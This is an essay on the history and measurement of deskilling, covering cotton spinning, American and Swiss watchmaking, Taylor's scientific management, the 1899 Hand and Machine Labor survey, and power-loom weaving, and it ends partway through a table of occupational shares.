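# Technologies That Lowered Skill Requirements and What They Did to the Quality of Work

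## What it means for a technology to lower the skill a job needs

A technology lowers the skill a job needs when it lets people with less training do acceptable work. Spinning machines did this for thread-making in the eighteenth century, and calculators, spreadsheets and autopilots later did it for arithmetic, financial modelling and flying. Sociologists and economists call this change *deskilling*. Writers have argued about it since the early cotton mills, partly because people often use the word to mean different things.

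Deskilling can mean a fall in the skill a job requires or a fall in the skill a person has. A master weaver who takes a job minding a power loom has moved to work that requires less skill, but can still weave by hand at first. A pilot may grow rusty even though the job stays just as demanding. Neither kind of deskilling by itself determines whether the quality of the work falls.

### Skill, understanding and quality

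The *skill requirement* of a job is the skill a person needs to produce an acceptable result with a given tool. Training time is the most convenient measure of it. Harry Braverman, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), quotes a British convention by which a skilled worker has trained for several years and a semi-skilled worker for two to twelve weeks. Official job labels are less reliable. In the 1930s Alba Edwards of the US Census Bureau classed everyone who operated a machine as semi-skilled, which ranked truck drivers above the teamsters who had managed horses. National figures therefore showed skill rising as trucks replaced wagons, though Braverman saw little reason to think that driving a truck takes longer to learn than handling a team.

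Some scholars also count autonomy, the freedom to decide how to do the work, as part of skill. Adler (2004), in *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production*, argues that this is the wrong measure because it counts what the independent craftsman lost but not the skill of coordinating with other people that replaced it.

The skill workers have is distinct from the skill their job requires. It can fade through disuse. It can also fail to form if a tool does the work during the years when a beginner would have learned it. This is called *never-skilling*, and it is hard to spot because the person has no earlier, better performance to compare with. Much skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people pass on through practice and never fully write down.

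*Understanding* is what a person can explain, estimate, check or do without the tool. A clerk with a calculator may get every sum right for a year and still not notice when a misplaced decimal point makes a bill ten times too large. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's answer without enough checking. Understanding matters most in the *fallback*, the person who must take over when the machine fails.

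That leaves *output quality*, or how good the product is, which takes more than one number to describe. Suppose three makers produce work scoring 40, 60 and 95 out of 100, an average of 65. All three then adopt a machine, and everyone's work scores 70. The average has risen by 5 points and the worst score by 30, but the best score has fallen by 25. The gap between best and worst has shrunk from 55 points to zero.

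Any claim about how a technology changed the quality of a product has to cover the average, the spread and the best examples separately. Someone who buys rope, and whose life may depend on its worst length, will say that quality has risen enormously. But a collector of the best maker's work has lost something that no rise in the average can replace.

The best work need not get worse, either. If the third maker keeps working by hand and still finds customers, the top score stays at 95. The average can also drop without anyone's work getting worse. If the machine brings in a thousand newcomers whose work scores 50, the average falls to about 50 even though the original three makers work exactly as before. None of these scores measures what the makers could do if the machine broke down.

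### The deskilling thesis

Andrew Ure, in *The Philosophy of the Manufacturers* (1835), presented the loss of skill in factory jobs as a goal. Ure, a Glasgow professor who admired the new mills, wrote that the principle of the factory system was "to substitute mechanical science for hand skill". One reason was cost. A mill owner near Stockport expected to save £50 a week by replacing nearly forty male spinners with self-acting mules, spinning machines that performed by themselves movements a skilled man had guided on older mules. Another reason was discipline, because Ure thought that more skilful workmen were more "self-willed and intractable", and that one such man's irregularities could damage a whole mechanical system. He listed three effects of better machinery: it makes some articles possible for the first time, it gets more work of the same quality out of each operative, and it replaces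 more skilled labour with less skilled.

In 1832 Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, described a way to lower skill requirements without new machines. It uses the *division of labour*, which means splitting one job into small tasks for different people. A worker who makes the whole article must be skilled enough for its hardest step, and the employer pays for that skill even during the easy steps. The Babbage principle is that an employer who splits the job can pay for only the skill each step needs.

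In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*, Babbage calculated how much pin-makers saved by dividing the work according to skill. Ten people, working in succession, needed a little over seven and a half hours of labour to make a pound of pins, roughly 5,500, at a wage cost of about 13 pence. The man who coated the pins with tin earned 72 pence a day, while the women who fixed on the heads, which took more than half the total time, earned 15. If the tinner had made the same pins alone, and just as fast, the labour would have cost about 46 pence, more than three and a half times as much. All of the saving comes from not paying a tinner's wage for lower-paid steps such as putting on heads. Dividing the work also means that most of the people in the workshop no longer need to know how to make a pin. Babbage held that the same principle applies to mental work.

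Karl Marx read Ure closely and used much of the same evidence to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx wrote that when a machine takes over the tool, the workman's skill in handling it "passes over to the machine". Most workers become machine-minders whose tasks grow more and more alike, while a small superior class of engineers and mechanics keeps the machinery running. Marx argued that employers wanted machines to defeat strikes as well as to save money. He claimed that one could write quite a history of inventions made since 1830 purely for use against strikes, the self-acting mule first among them. He cited James Nasmyth, inventor of the steam hammer, who had brought in self-acting machine tools after the engineers' strikes of 1851 and cut his adult workforce from 1,500 men to 750.

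Marx's argument doesn't require the goods to get worse, and some of the testimony he reprints suggests they improved. The Gilmour firm of Manchester spinners reported that new machinery had let it employ a third fewer workers in one department, and that its yarn was now so much better that weavers could get more cloth from it. The firm had a commercial interest in praising its yarn, but if the report is even roughly right, skill requirements fell and quality rose together in the same mill.

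Braverman's book revived the argument in the twentieth century and focused it on the manager more than the machine. Its main example is Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management". A machinist in Taylor's day worked from a drawing and decided how deep and how fast to cut the metal, what shape of tool to use, and whether to use a coolant. Taylor counted twelve such variables and, starting in 1880, spent twenty-six years testing them. He recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 experiments, which cut more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel into shavings, and condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best settings for each job. From then on, his machinists had to follow instructions drawn from the slide rule instead of using their own judgement.

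Braverman saw a general method in Taylor's system. Managers collect what the workers know and reduce it to rules, move the planning into an office away from the people who do the work, and then use their monopoly of the knowledge to dictate each step. Taylor was open about the purpose, writing that his system would reach its full possibilities only when "men who are of smaller calibre and attainments", and therefore cheaper, ran almost all the machines in the shop.

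Taylor's experiments produced a great deal of knowledge about cutting metal, some of it presumably new to everyone. This makes it hard to call the change a plain loss, because the firm knew more than before even though the lathe operator needed to know less. Braverman accepted this and made it central to his complaint, arguing that the more science goes into a process, the less the worker understands of it. For the same reason, he distrusted claims that "average skill" was rising, which he compared to telling a man with one foot in a fire and the other in ice water that he is comfortable on average.

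### The case that machines raise skill as well

Babbage noticed that the new work often required more skill than the old, and that people who watch only the machine's operator overlook those who design and build it. Economists have since argued more precisely that a job is a bundle of tasks, some harder than others, and that the effect of automation depends on which tasks the machine takes over. Bookkeepers who no longer have to add up columns are left mostly with work that requires judgement, which fewer people can do. But almost anyone with a licence can drive a taxi once drivers no longer need to memorise the streets.

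Autor and Thompson explain in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that removing a job's simple tasks shuts out less expert workers and raises the pay of those who stay, while removing its hard tasks lets newcomers in and tends to push pay down. The data they assembled for *Expertise* (2025) fit this pattern. Wages rose and employment fell where automation eliminated inexpert tasks, and the reverse happened where it eliminated expert tasks. This is good evidence that one technology can deskill some jobs and upgrade others. However, wages measure how scarce an expertise is, and do not directly measure what workers understand or how good their products are.

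The figures for the workforce as a whole mostly count against Braverman's deskilling thesis. Adler reports that in the United States, farmers and farm labourers fell from 38 per cent of workers in 1900 to 4 per cent in 2000, while professional and technical workers rose from 4 per cent to 16. The share of 17-year-olds who had finished high school rose from about 6 per cent in 1900 to over 80 per cent by the end of the century. Braverman argued that the census ignored many of the skills farm hands had, and that schools keep young people off the streets whether or not industry needs what they learn there. Adler grants some truth in both points. But employers kept paying a premium for education even as educated workers became plentiful, which is hard to explain if the jobs did not use that education. Studies that measure skill independently have mostly found a modest rise.

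Researchers disagree about deskilling partly because they study different things. Spenner (1983), in *Deciphering Prometheus*, observed that studies of the whole economy tended to show little net change in skill, while case studies of single industries showed sharp movements both up and down. A job can come to need less skill while the mix of jobs shifts towards demanding ones, and a national average combines the two effects. VoxEU's *Deskilling among manufacturing production workers* points out that Braverman's claim concerned production workers, whose skills may have lost market value after years of badly paid apprenticeship.

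The thesis holds up better for that group. In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023) compared the same manufacturing operations done by hand and by machine. In about 36 per cent of them, the machine method gave a larger share of the working time to less skilled workers. Particular trades do seem to have lost skills that took years to acquire, although the broader claim that work in general needs less and less skill looks wrong. The national average can rise because a country trains more engineers, but that doesn't help a shoemaker whose trade has lost its skills.

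### What would show a lasting decline

People in most periods have complained about lost skill and shoddy goods. Checking such a complaint first requires measurements from before and after the technology arrived, on the same scale. Researchers often express the gap between two groups as an *effect size*, the difference between their averages measured in standard deviations. If a test's scores have a standard deviation of 10, a 5-point difference is an effect size of 0.5. A *meta-analysis* pools the results of many earlier studies, which usually gives a steadier estimate than any one of them.

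A drop in skill between the two dates is still not enough to show that the technology caused it, because other things change as well. Suppose that American high-school graduates had done worse at mental arithmetic in 1990 than in 1900. Calculators might be the cause, but so might the change in who graduated. Graduates were a small minority of their age group in 1900 and most of it in 1990, so the average could have fallen even if no child was worse at arithmetic than he or she would have been in 1900. The technology's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The best way to estimate that difference is an experiment that gives the tool to some people at random and withholds it from others. Historians can rarely run one, so they have to compare similar groups that adopted the tool at different times, or the same task done with and without the tool.

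Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, argue that the full effects of a technology on labour take whole working lives, and sometimes generations, to appear. An early decline may reverse as people learn to use the tool well or engineers improve it.

Quality may also recover when skill does not. In the example of the three makers, suppose that after ten years a better machine produces work that scores 96, slightly better than the best work ever made by hand. By then the third maker has retired, and nobody else has learned to make work by hand that scores 95. A study that ended after the first year would have reported the temporary fall in the best work but missed the possibly permanent loss of hand skill.

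## Cotton thread and watches: accuracy built into the machine

In both cotton spinning and watchmaking, machines took over work that had required trained workers, and the quality of most ordinary goods seems to have risen. Surviving eighteenth-century cloth is better evidence of quality than a spinning firm's praise for its own yarn, because anyone with a microscope can count the threads in the cloth. Similarly, a buyer can check any watch against a good clock.

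### Spinning by hand and by machine

Raw cotton is a mass of short fibres, many about an inch long. A hand spinner makes yarn by drawing the fibres out of a loose roll so that they slide past one another into a thin strand. She twists the strand until friction holds the fibres together, then winds the yarn onto a spindle and starts again. On the Indian spinning wheel, which Europeans called the jersey wheel, one hand turned the wheel while the other drew out the cotton. Drawing and twisting happened together, and the timing was difficult. Twisting too early locked the fibres and left a lump, and twisting too late let the strand fall apart.

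A hand spinner felt the yarn forming between her fingers and kept correcting her movements, so her body was part of the mechanism. The economic historian Alka Raman calls this "intelligent spinning" in *From Hand to Machine Interview*, a conversation with Parthasarathi and colleagues. Finer yarn required finding or training a better spinner.

James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, which dates from the 1760s, let a hand spinner make several threads at once. One wheel drove a row of spindles, and a sliding clasp gripped the cotton for all of them. The spinner pulled the clasp back with one hand to draw out the fibres and turned the wheel with the other to twist them, then pushed the clasp forward while the yarn wound onto the spindles. She still set the pace of the draw. Jenny yarn was usually too weak for the warp, the threads stretched tight along the loom, so weavers used it for the weft, the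 threads that cross the warp.

Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, took over the drawing as well. The cotton passed through several pairs of rollers, each pair turning faster than the one before it. If the last pair turns six times as fast as the first, every inch of cotton comes out as six inches, each with a sixth as much fibre. Gears fixed that ratio, so as long as the cotton going in was even, the thread came out equally thin whoever was minding the frame. A rotating arm called a flyer then twisted the thread and wound it onto a bobbin without a pause. The attendant only had to supply fresh cotton and join broken ends.

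In Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779, rollers fed partly drawn cotton to spindles on a carriage, which rolled away from the rollers while the spindles twisted the strands. The carriage moved slightly faster than the rollers delivered the cotton, so it stretched the strands. Twist gathers first in the thin parts of a strand and makes them resist stretching, so the pull drew out the thick parts and made the thread more even. The carriage wound up the yarn on its way back, the step that self-acting mules later automated.

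In her thesis, *Learning from the muse* (2021), Raman connects these machines to specific things British spinners could not do. They could not spin cotton warp that was both fine and strong, so the earliest British "cottons" had a linen warp. She describes the jenny as a basic mechanisation of the Indian process. The water frame then made all-cotton cloth possible, and the mule extended this to fine cloth, including muslin.

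From then on, finer yarn required a better machine, with truer rollers or steadier spindles. Once a machine-maker had worked out how to build these parts, every machine of that design could have them, whereas an exceptional hand spinner could pass on her skill only by teaching it. Mule spinners still had a lot to learn, and Raman stresses that more complex machinery took more mechanical skill to run. But a person could have that skill without being able to spin fine thread on a wheel.

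### Thread counts in surviving cloth

Raman examined surviving British and Indian textiles under a digital microscope to see whether the cloth itself improved. She measured quality by *thread count*, which here means the number of threads in an inch of cloth. It tends to rise as yarn gets finer, because more thin threads fit side by side. It differs from *yarn count*, which measures the fineness of the yarn.

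In *How Indian cottons steered British industrialisation* (2020), Raman reports that the thread count of British cloth rose by 60 per cent between 1747 and 1782, the decades of the jenny, water frame and mule, and by a further 24 per cent between 1782 and 1816. Compounded, the two rises come to about 98 per cent. Raman puts the total at 99 per cent, and the difference is presumably rounding.

Some of the samples come from an album of dress fabrics that belonged to Barbara Johnson, a middle-class Englishwoman. A piece from the mid-1740s has 115 threads per inch and a coarse, very uneven weft. One from 1768 has 141, about 23 per cent more, and its yarn is more regular. Both have a linen warp. Raman thinks a jenny may have spun the yarn in the later piece. A good hand spinner could also have made it, so the two samples don't prove what caused the change.

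Thread count is also only one aspect of quality. In *Indian Cotton Textiles and British Industrialisation* (2022), Raman shows another piece from the album, a muslin of 1814 with only 130 threads per inch. By thread count alone it is worse than the cloth of 1768, but it is all cotton, which British manufacturers had been struggling to make. A weaver can space fine threads apart to keep a fabric light, which lowers the count without making the cloth worse. The muslin also shows how widely individual pieces varied. If the typical cloth of 1747 had about 115 threads per inch, a 99 per cent rise would put the typical cloth of 1816 near 229, far above the muslin's 130.

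Even more important, Raman's percentages compare machine-spun British cloth with the work of British hand spinners, who were poor at this job. A comparison with skilled Indian spinners would have shown a much smaller gain, and perhaps a loss.

The thread counts also cannot separate the effect of the machines from that of other changes. Many historians partly credit better cotton, whose longer fibres are easier to spin. Raman answers that the quality of cloth also depends on skill and technique. That seems right, but it leaves open how much of the 99 per cent is due to each. People may also have been more likely to keep their better fabrics, although this would distort the trend only if the habit grew stronger over time.

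In her 2022 journal article *Indian cotton textiles and British industrialization*, Raman concludes that British cottons approached the quality of handmade Indian ones but did not surpass it. Indian cloth remained finer in every category she examined under the microscope. She also describes an 1866 test by John Forbes Watson of the India Museum in London, who took apart two of the best Indian muslins and two of the best from Britain and France. The Indian muslins were finer and stronger. Forbes Watson singled out the muslin of Dhaka and concluded that British manufacturers had "something still to do". Nearly ninety years after the mule was invented, ordinary British cloth was far better than it had been, but the best cloth in the world was still made from hand-spun yarn.

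British manufacturers knew what to aim for because Indian cottons were already on sale in Britain. In *From muse to machines*, Raman describes these cottons as the market-approved benchmark for quality, print and finish. She argues that this is why improvements in quality came before improvements in speed, since there was little point in making cloth faster until it was good enough to sell beside the Indian product.

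Inferior cloth can also make money, and much British cloth did sell around the world because it was cheap enough to replace often. Raman answers this objection by arguing that even low-quality cloth has to be adequate before anyone will buy it. That answer weakens her argument even as it meets the objection, because any cloth that finds a buyer is adequate in that sense. Her case is stronger for all-cotton cloth and fine cottons, which British makers clearly could not produce at first.

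### American watches at the 1876 exhibition

Swiss watchmakers of the 1870s had already divided their labour. Under a system called *établissage*, small workshops and people working at home each made one part or carried out one operation, and a merchant-manufacturer had the parts assembled. But the parts were not uniform. Workers adjusted the parts of each watch to fit one another, so a wheel from one watch might not work in another.

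The American Watch Company at Waltham, Massachusetts, made watch parts by machine to fixed dimensions. It took this approach from arms factories, which had tried to make guns whose parts would fit any other gun of the same model. A machine with a fixed stop cuts each wheel to the same size whoever feeds it, so the operator needs much less skill than the people who build and set the machine. According to Edouard Favre-Perret, a Swiss commissioner at the exhibition, a Waltham owner could order a replacement part by postcard without sending in the part it had to fit.

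Waltham applied the same approach to the part of the watch that keeps time, a balance wheel that swings back and forth against a fine coiled hairspring. One full swing takes T = 2π√(I/k), where I is the wheel's resistance to being turned and k is the stiffness of the spring. A spring only 1 per cent too stiff makes the watch run about 0.5 per cent fast, or roughly seven minutes a day. Traditionally, a watchmaker found the right spring by trial and correction. At Waltham, the foreman handed the adjuster a spring that already matched the watch. When Favre-Perret described this to an audience of Swiss watchmakers, the newspaper account noted a "sensation" in the hall.

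Favre-Perret spoke at La Chaux-de-Fonds, a centre of the Swiss watch trade, on 14 November 1876, just after the exhibition in Philadelphia had closed. The New Zealand Times printed extracts the following May. In *Watchmaking in the United States*, Favre-Perret describes an informal test. He asked Waltham's director for a watch of the fifth grade, which cost 75 francs without its case, and took one at random from a large safe. The director offered to keep it for two or three days to check how it ran, but Favre-Perret refused because he wanted an ordinary example. He set it by an accurate clock in Paris. By the sixth day it was 32 seconds out, or between five and six seconds a day.

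Back in Switzerland, he found that the watch's rate varied by 4 to 8 seconds when he changed its position, and only slightly in a heated room. These are hard tests, because gravity acts differently on the balance in each position and heat weakens the spring. One of the best adjusters in Le Locle then took the watch apart, declared himself "completely overwhelmed" and said that the Swiss would not find its equal among fifty thousand of their own.

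One watch cannot establish an average, and the safe may have held the factory's better stock. Nobody timed fifty thousand Swiss watches, or even a handful at the same price, so the adjuster's remark records an expert's astonishment, not a measurement. Favre-Perret also wanted to alarm his audience, though as a Swiss manufacturer praising a competitor, he otherwise had little reason to make the American watch look better than it was.

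Other Swiss visitors carried out a more formal trial. The industry's association in the Jura, the main watchmaking region, had sent Jacques David, an engineer at the watch firm Longines, and Théodore Gribi, who held a similar post at another company. According to *1876*, a collectors' history of the exhibition, they tested ten Waltham watches at the fair's observatory and then toured American factories from August to November. *The Year the Swiss Watch Industry Almost Disappeared* (2019), which summarises David's report, states that many of Waltham's better watches kept time to within 1 to 4 seconds a day. Ten watches are a better sample than one, but the trial included only American watches, so it doesn't show how large their lead over Swiss ones was.

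The difference in output is clearer. Favre-Perret estimated that some 40,000 Swiss workers made about 40 watches each per year, compared with 150 per worker in the United States. His figures for Waltham roughly agree. There, 900 workers made 425 movements (the working part of a watch, without the case) a day, or about 142 each over a year of 300 working days. The Americans paid higher wages than the Swiss, and David thought they could not have competed without their machines.

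Retailers had other reasons to like American watches. Waltham took back defective ones and repaired them at the factory, while Swiss watches needed specially skilled repairers. American movements also came in standard sizes, so shops could stock ready-made cases. These advantages came from uniformity as much as from accuracy, and would have helped sales even if Swiss watches had kept time equally well.

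Two conditions help explain why quality rose in cotton and watchmaking as the operator's skill mattered less. Much of the quality of yarn or a watch comes from regularity, which engineers could build into gears, rollers and cutting tools. Buyers could also judge the result by comparing British cotton with Indian cotton, or by checking a watch against a public clock. If they had been unable to tell the difference, manufacturers could have used the same machines to sell worse goods at a higher profit.

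The exceptions fit this explanation. Buyers could see that the finest Indian muslin was better, but British machine-makers had not found a way to match it, and hand spinners kept their lead. Favre-Perret likewise noted that the Swiss still led the Americans in complicated watches, meaning those with extra functions such as chimes.

### How the Swiss responded

David's first report ran to 108 handwritten pages and described American production from raw metal to finished watch. In *American and Swiss Watchmaking in 1876*, the English translation of his reports, he warned that the Swiss industry would be destroyed unless it acted at once. Its leaders ignored him for two months, so he wrote a second report attacking them for not taking the danger seriously. He wanted them to build their own factories. "Let us take their tools, imitate their workmen and their methods," he urged. The association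 allowed only a few handwritten copies because it feared that Americans would regard the work as industrial sabotage. The reports did not become public until Longines published a facsimile in 1992.

The alarm had a commercial cause as well as a technical one. Swiss watch exports to the United States had fallen from more than 18 million francs in 1872 to under 5 million by 1876, according to *1876*. But a severe depression had begun in 1873, and Favre-Perret acknowledged that trade was bad in both countries, so we can't tell from the fall how strongly buyers preferred American watches.

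Swiss firms brought in machines and built factories over the following decades, although the argument among watchmakers went on until the 1900s. Donzé (2015), in *History of the Swiss Watch Industry*, estimates that Swiss firms controlled about 90 per cent of the world market around 1900. That share is evidence that Swiss watches had become competitive again, but not that the average Swiss watch had become more accurate, because buyers also cared about price and style.

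English watchmakers had seen the same exhibits at Philadelphia. They included some of the finest craftsmen in the world, but most kept to traditional methods, and their trade shrank almost to nothing over the next few decades. Their skill did not protect them once most buyers could get a reliable watch for less.

*From the Industrial District to the Global Firm* (Donzé, 2017) describes how the Swiss partly mechanised watchmaking rather than simply copying Waltham. This made production more systematic without reducing the industry to a few standard products. Hundreds of firms still bought parts from specialist suppliers and offered a huge range of designs and prices, and watchmaking schools trained technical staff for them. In 1901 the watch and jewellery trade had 663 factories with 24,858 workers, an average of about 37 each, and more than 28,000 people still worked at home.

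Even so, output per worker at the larger firms had changed greatly. Longines, where David had been an engineer, employed 853 people in 1905 and made an estimated 130,000 watches, or about 152 per worker. That was almost exactly the American figure Favre-Perret reported in 1876.

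## Factory work: smaller tasks, fewer craftsmen and new skills

Nineteenth-century factories usually introduced powered machines and, at the same time, gave each worker a smaller part of the product to make. Either change could let an employer hire less-skilled people, so comparing a workshop with a factory doesn't show how much each change mattered. The best evidence for separating their effects comes from *Hand and Machine Labor*, a huge survey that the US Department of Labor published in 1899.

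Congress had ordered the survey in 1894, while some of the men who knew the old methods were still alive. For each of 672 products, the department's agents compared a factory that used the most advanced machinery with a workshop that used traditional hand methods. For most products, they had to find employers or workmen who had once done the job by hand, in one case as long ago as 1813. They listed every operation in order, with the worker's job title, the tools, the time taken and the source of power. The two volumes run to almost 1,600 pages, and Carroll Wright, the commissioner in charge, thought it impossible to add up the figures. Economists have only recently digitised the figures.

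### One hundred pairs of shoes

One entry covers 100 pairs of men's medium-grade lace shoes in calf leather. The hand figures came from a shoemaker who made a single pair to order, and the machine figures from a factory that made 1,500 pairs. The agents scaled both to 100 pairs. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) report in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* that the shoemaker's work involved 72 operations and the factory's 173, 80 of which used steam power.

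The shoemaker traced each customer's feet and carved a last, the wooden form that gives a shoe its shape. This took about 54 minutes a pair. The factory instead bought lasts in standard sizes from a specialist supplier and used them for thousands of pairs. Customers with unusual feet presumably got a worse fit, even if the stitching was just as good.

The factory split other steps into several. The shoemaker selected and sorted leather in one operation, while the factory used eight because it sorted the pieces for the soles, insoles, uppers and other parts separately. The factory also had tasks that the workshop did not, such as firing the steam engine. But many workshop steps had an exact counterpart in the factory. For example, cutting out the sock linings was the fifth operation in the workshop and the sixth in the factory.

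The agents recorded these matches, so we can see who did the same work under each system. For their study of deskilling, Atack and colleagues used 4,398 matches from 550 products. About 77 per cent paired one hand operation with one machine operation. In the rest, the same stage of work took several operations under one system or both. They left out operations that existed under only one system because these had no counterpart to compare. This was reasonable, but it excluded some of the new skilled work, such as maintaining the machinery.

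Skilled manual workers did 43 per cent of the work in the average hand operation and 12 per cent in its factory equivalent. The share of semi-skilled workers rose from 51 to 83 per cent. In 30 per cent of the matches, skilled workers went from doing all of the work to doing none. These matches make up most of the 36 per cent of operations that shifted towards less skilled workers.

Wright's staff knew that a factory could save on skill by making worse goods, so they tried to choose products for which the machine-made version was at least as good. They judged the handmade version better in only a small fraction of cases. The survey contains many products that took less skill to make in a factory, with no loss of quality that the staff could see. But because they chose products partly for the quality of the machine-made version, we can't use the survey to estimate how often factory goods in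 general were worse.

### Powered machinery and the division of labour

Comparing the operations that used steam with those that didn't would give a misleading estimate of the machines' effects. Factory owners chose which operations to mechanise, presumably those that promised the largest savings, and these may have differed from the rest in other ways that affected who did the work. Economists therefore look for an *instrumental variable*, something that changes the chance of mechanisation but doesn't affect the workers' skill in any other way.

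Atack and colleagues used the verbs in the survey to build a measure of whether each operation could have been mechanized. The description of an operation usually began with a word such as "cutting" or "finishing". The team gave only a list of these words to a colleague who knew the history of technology, and the colleague sorted them by whether a machine anywhere in the world could have done the job by the end of the nineteenth century. Cutting, sewing, smoothing and stitching were classed as feasible, and making, overseeing, finishing and marking were not. The classification therefore depended on which machines had been invented, which an owner could not decide, rather than on which machines the owner bought.

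Operations with a feasible verb were about 31 percentage points more likely to use powered machinery. The estimates imply that they were also about 3 points more likely to have passed to less skilled workers. If the verb mattered only because of the machinery, the ratio of these figures implies that mechanising an operation raised its chance of deskilling by about 10 points. Since 55 per cent of the factory operations used powered machines, the machines account for about 5.6 (0.101 × 0.553) of the 36 percentage points of deskilling, or roughly 16 per cent.

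The margin of error is wide, from about 4 to 27 per cent, but even 27 per cent would leave most of the deskilling unexplained. The method may also overstate the effect of machines. Even without steam, stitching is repetitive enough to give to someone with little training, while overseeing would probably stay with a skilled person in any factory. The verbs would then partly measure how easy a task was to delegate.

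The division of labour seems to have mattered much more than powered machinery. In the workshops, the average worker carried out 49 per cent of the operations needed to make a product, compared with 9 per cent in the factories. This difference accounts for about 45 per cent of the deskilling, against 8 per cent for powered machinery in the same calculation. The economists had no instrumental variable for the division of labour, so the larger figure is a correlation and may include the effects of other changes. But about 45 per cent of the matched factory operations used no powered machinery, and even in those the share of skilled manual workers fell from 42 to 18 per cent, which steam can't have caused directly.

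Steam engines may have had an indirect effect, because they favoured large factories, which divided the work more finely. Some of the effect attributed to the division of labour in the calculation may therefore have begun with the engine. But factory owners were dividing work long before steam power was common. The calculation's result fits Babbage's account of pin-making.

### What job titles can show

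The survey didn't test anyone's skill, so Atack and colleagues judged it by job title, sorting the 1,703 titles into white-collar, skilled manual, semi-skilled and unskilled groups. Two researchers sorted the titles separately and agreed about 94 per cent of the time, so the results were at least consistent. But the sorting followed a scheme that goes back to Alba Edwards, the census official whose labels ranked truck drivers above teamsters. It put the most common title, "machine hand", in the semi-skilled group whatever the machine.

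A job title also reflects the worker's range of skills more than the difficulty of the task. Sorting leather counts as skilled work when a shoemaker does it, because the shoemaker can also make the rest of the shoe. A factory worker who only sorts leather counts as semi-skilled, even if months of practice have made that person better at it. The 36 per cent figure is therefore strong evidence that factories needed fewer people who could make a whole product, but weaker evidence that each step had become easier to do well.

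The survey focused on the most advanced factories of its day, so it probably exaggerates deskilling in manufacturing as a whole. Job titles can also hide gains in skill. Alexandra de Pleijt and Jacob Weisdorf used job titles to trace the skills of English workers from 1550 to 1850. They classed wrights as high-skilled, tailors as medium-skilled and weavers as low-skilled, according to Marginal Revolution's *The loss of skill in the Industrial Revolution* (2014). A weaver gets the same label for working one handloom as for running several power looms, although the two jobs require very different abilities.

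### How one weaver came to tend seven looms

In 1802 an American weaver worked one handloom. By 1902 a weaver tended seven or eight power looms and made over 25 times as much comparable cloth in an hour. According to figures in James Bessen's *More Machines or Better Machines?* (2008), output per loom rose from about 1.5 yards an hour to 5.1, or 3.4 times as much, and the number of looms per weaver rose about sevenfold. Multiplied together, these changes account for the roughly 25-fold increase.

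A power loom raised and lowered the warp threads, sent the shuttle across with the weft and beat the new thread into place. It couldn't mend a broken thread, and until the end of the nineteenth century it couldn't replace the bobbin when the yarn ran out. The loom had to stop for these jobs, so its output depended on how quickly the weaver restarted it. A loom that could weave four yards an hour made three if it ran 75 per cent of the time. A beginner might keep it running only 20 per cent of the time and make 0.8 yards an hour.

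Extra looms made it harder to keep each one running. Suppose a loom runs for six minutes between stops and each repair takes one minute. It runs for six minutes out of every seven, or 86 per cent of the time. If the weaver is busy elsewhere and takes two minutes to reach it, that falls to six minutes out of nine, or 67 per cent. Weavers had to learn to anticipate stoppages, catch faults before they ruined much cloth and decide which loom to deal with first. In a later version of the study, *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (2012), Bessen found that better workers also spent less time simply watching the looms.

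Mechanisation raised the return to skill on the tasks that remained, as *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?* (Bessen, 2011) concludes. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) reports that a handloom weaver spent about 65 per cent of working time sending the shuttle across and 35 per cent on setting up and repairs. Learning to do setup and repairs twice as fast would save 17.5 per cent of the weaver's time, enough to make about 21 per cent more cloth. When the loom moves the shuttle by itself, repairs and refills take up most of the weaver's active work, so doing them twice as fast could let one person run nearly twice as many looms.

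Payroll records from a mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, show that new weavers kept improving for six months or more, quickly at first and then more slowly. Those who started on three or four looms took longer to learn than those who started on two. When the Lowell mills moved their weavers from two looms to three in 1842, even experienced weavers couldn't keep up, and the mills slowed the looms by about 15 per cent. The weavers needed between a year and eighteen months to manage three looms at the old speed. Bessen estimates that the mills lost about 15 per cent of a year's output from each loom while the weavers learned.

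The Lowell mill used essentially the same looms from 1835 to 1855, yet the average number of looms per weaver rose from 1.8 to 3.4 and each weaver's hourly output rose by about 80 per cent. Known improvements to the equipment explain a gain of 7 per cent at most, so Bessen credits most of the increase to learning. Those two decades were unusual because they fell between two periods of major invention. For the century as a whole, Bessen attributes between a third and a half of the gains from technical change to what weavers learned on the job, and the rest to inventions.

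Some historians have seen the third loom as a way to make the weavers work harder for the same money. Bessen replies that the mills didn't cut the rate they paid for each piece of cloth until August 1842, so the weavers had most to gain from extra effort in June and July. Yet their productivity showed no clear rise until early 1844. This timing fits learning better than effort alone, though the weavers may well have worked harder too. The critics have a stronger case on pay. By January 1843 the piece rate was 28 per cent lower than a year earlier, so a weaver who had mastered the third loom was making 50 per cent more cloth for about 8 per cent more money (1.5 × 0.72 = 1.08).

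Schooling was only loosely related to this new skill. Before 1842 most Lowell weavers were literate farm girls who stayed only a short time. Literate workers learned the looms faster, but local people stayed longer, which gave the mills more time to recover the cost of training. The mills then hired more local residents, including Irish immigrants and people who couldn't read (Bessen 2003, *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*). If skill had been measured by education, it might have appeared to decline just as the weavers were learning to run more looms.

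Power-loom weavers knew less about the whole process than handloom weavers, who had also prepared the warp and coated it with starch. The mills gave those jobs to other workers. Okazaki describes a similar change in Japanese silk weaving in the early twentieth century, where power looms took over the routine motions and weavers concentrated on stopping the looms and supplying them with thread. Bessen's figures cover only a standard range of coarse cloth, so they are a fair measure of productivity but don't show whether skilled weavers made better fabric.

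### Craft jobs and the wider economy

While operatives were learning to run machines, factories were also hiring more office workers. A large factory that sold to distant customers needed managers, clerks and salespeople, whereas the owner of a small shop had often done all this work alone. Katz and Margo (2014), in *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, used census records to track changes in the mix of jobs. Their figures, rounded here, show each group as a percentage of all workers aged ten and over.

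| Group | Manufacturing, 1850 | Manufacturing, 1910 | Whole economy, 1850 | Whole economy, 1910 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White-collar | 3 | 12 | 7 | 20 |
| Skilled manual | 39 | 23 | 12 | 12 |
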